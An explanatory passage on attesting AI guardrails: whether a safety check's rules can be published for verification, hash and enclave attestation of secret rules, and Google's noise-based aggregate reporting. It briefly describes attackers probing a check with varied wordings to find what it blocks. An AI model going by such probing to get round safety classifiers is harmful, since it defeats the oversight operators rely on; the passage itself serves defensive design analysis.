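Users can't tell what a sealed check looks for unless they can examine its rules, but anyone who can examine the rules can look for ways around them. Jin and colleagues accept this risk, because their method can prove that a guardrail ran only if the guardrail is published.

Keeping the rules secret slows attackers down but doesn't stop them, because they can still try different wordings and see what the check blocks. An operator that doesn't receive the check's verdicts may not notice these attempts.

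How much an attacker gains from seeing the rules depends on the kind of rule. A list of forbidden phrases is nearly useless once it is public. Anthropic lets any Claude Code user print the classifier's default rules, which forbid actions such as sending internal data to outsiders. Knowing that rule doesn't help an attacker much, because the classifier judges what an action would do rather than how the command is worded. A firm could publish such rules and keep its examples of recent attacks private.

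Attesting a secret rule set with a hash shows whether the rules have changed, but not what they are. An enclave could also run tests on the rules and sign the results together with the hash. Such tests could show that the rules ignore the names of 10,000 journalists, but not that they ignore every journalist or that they don't react to the code name of a merger. Jin and colleagues mention similar research on "attestable audits", which let users confirm that the model they are talking to has passed an audit.

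Google's system avoids the question by adding noise to what it releases. Its policy fixes the program that adds the noise and how strong the protection is, but doesn't have to specify what the language model does with each upload. Even if Google secretly told the model to look for one person's name, the noise would hide whether that person's upload contained it. This works because Google wants only totals. When a check reports on an identifiable customer, noise strong enough to hide the answer would make the report useless, so the customer has to see the rules or trust an auditor who has seen them.
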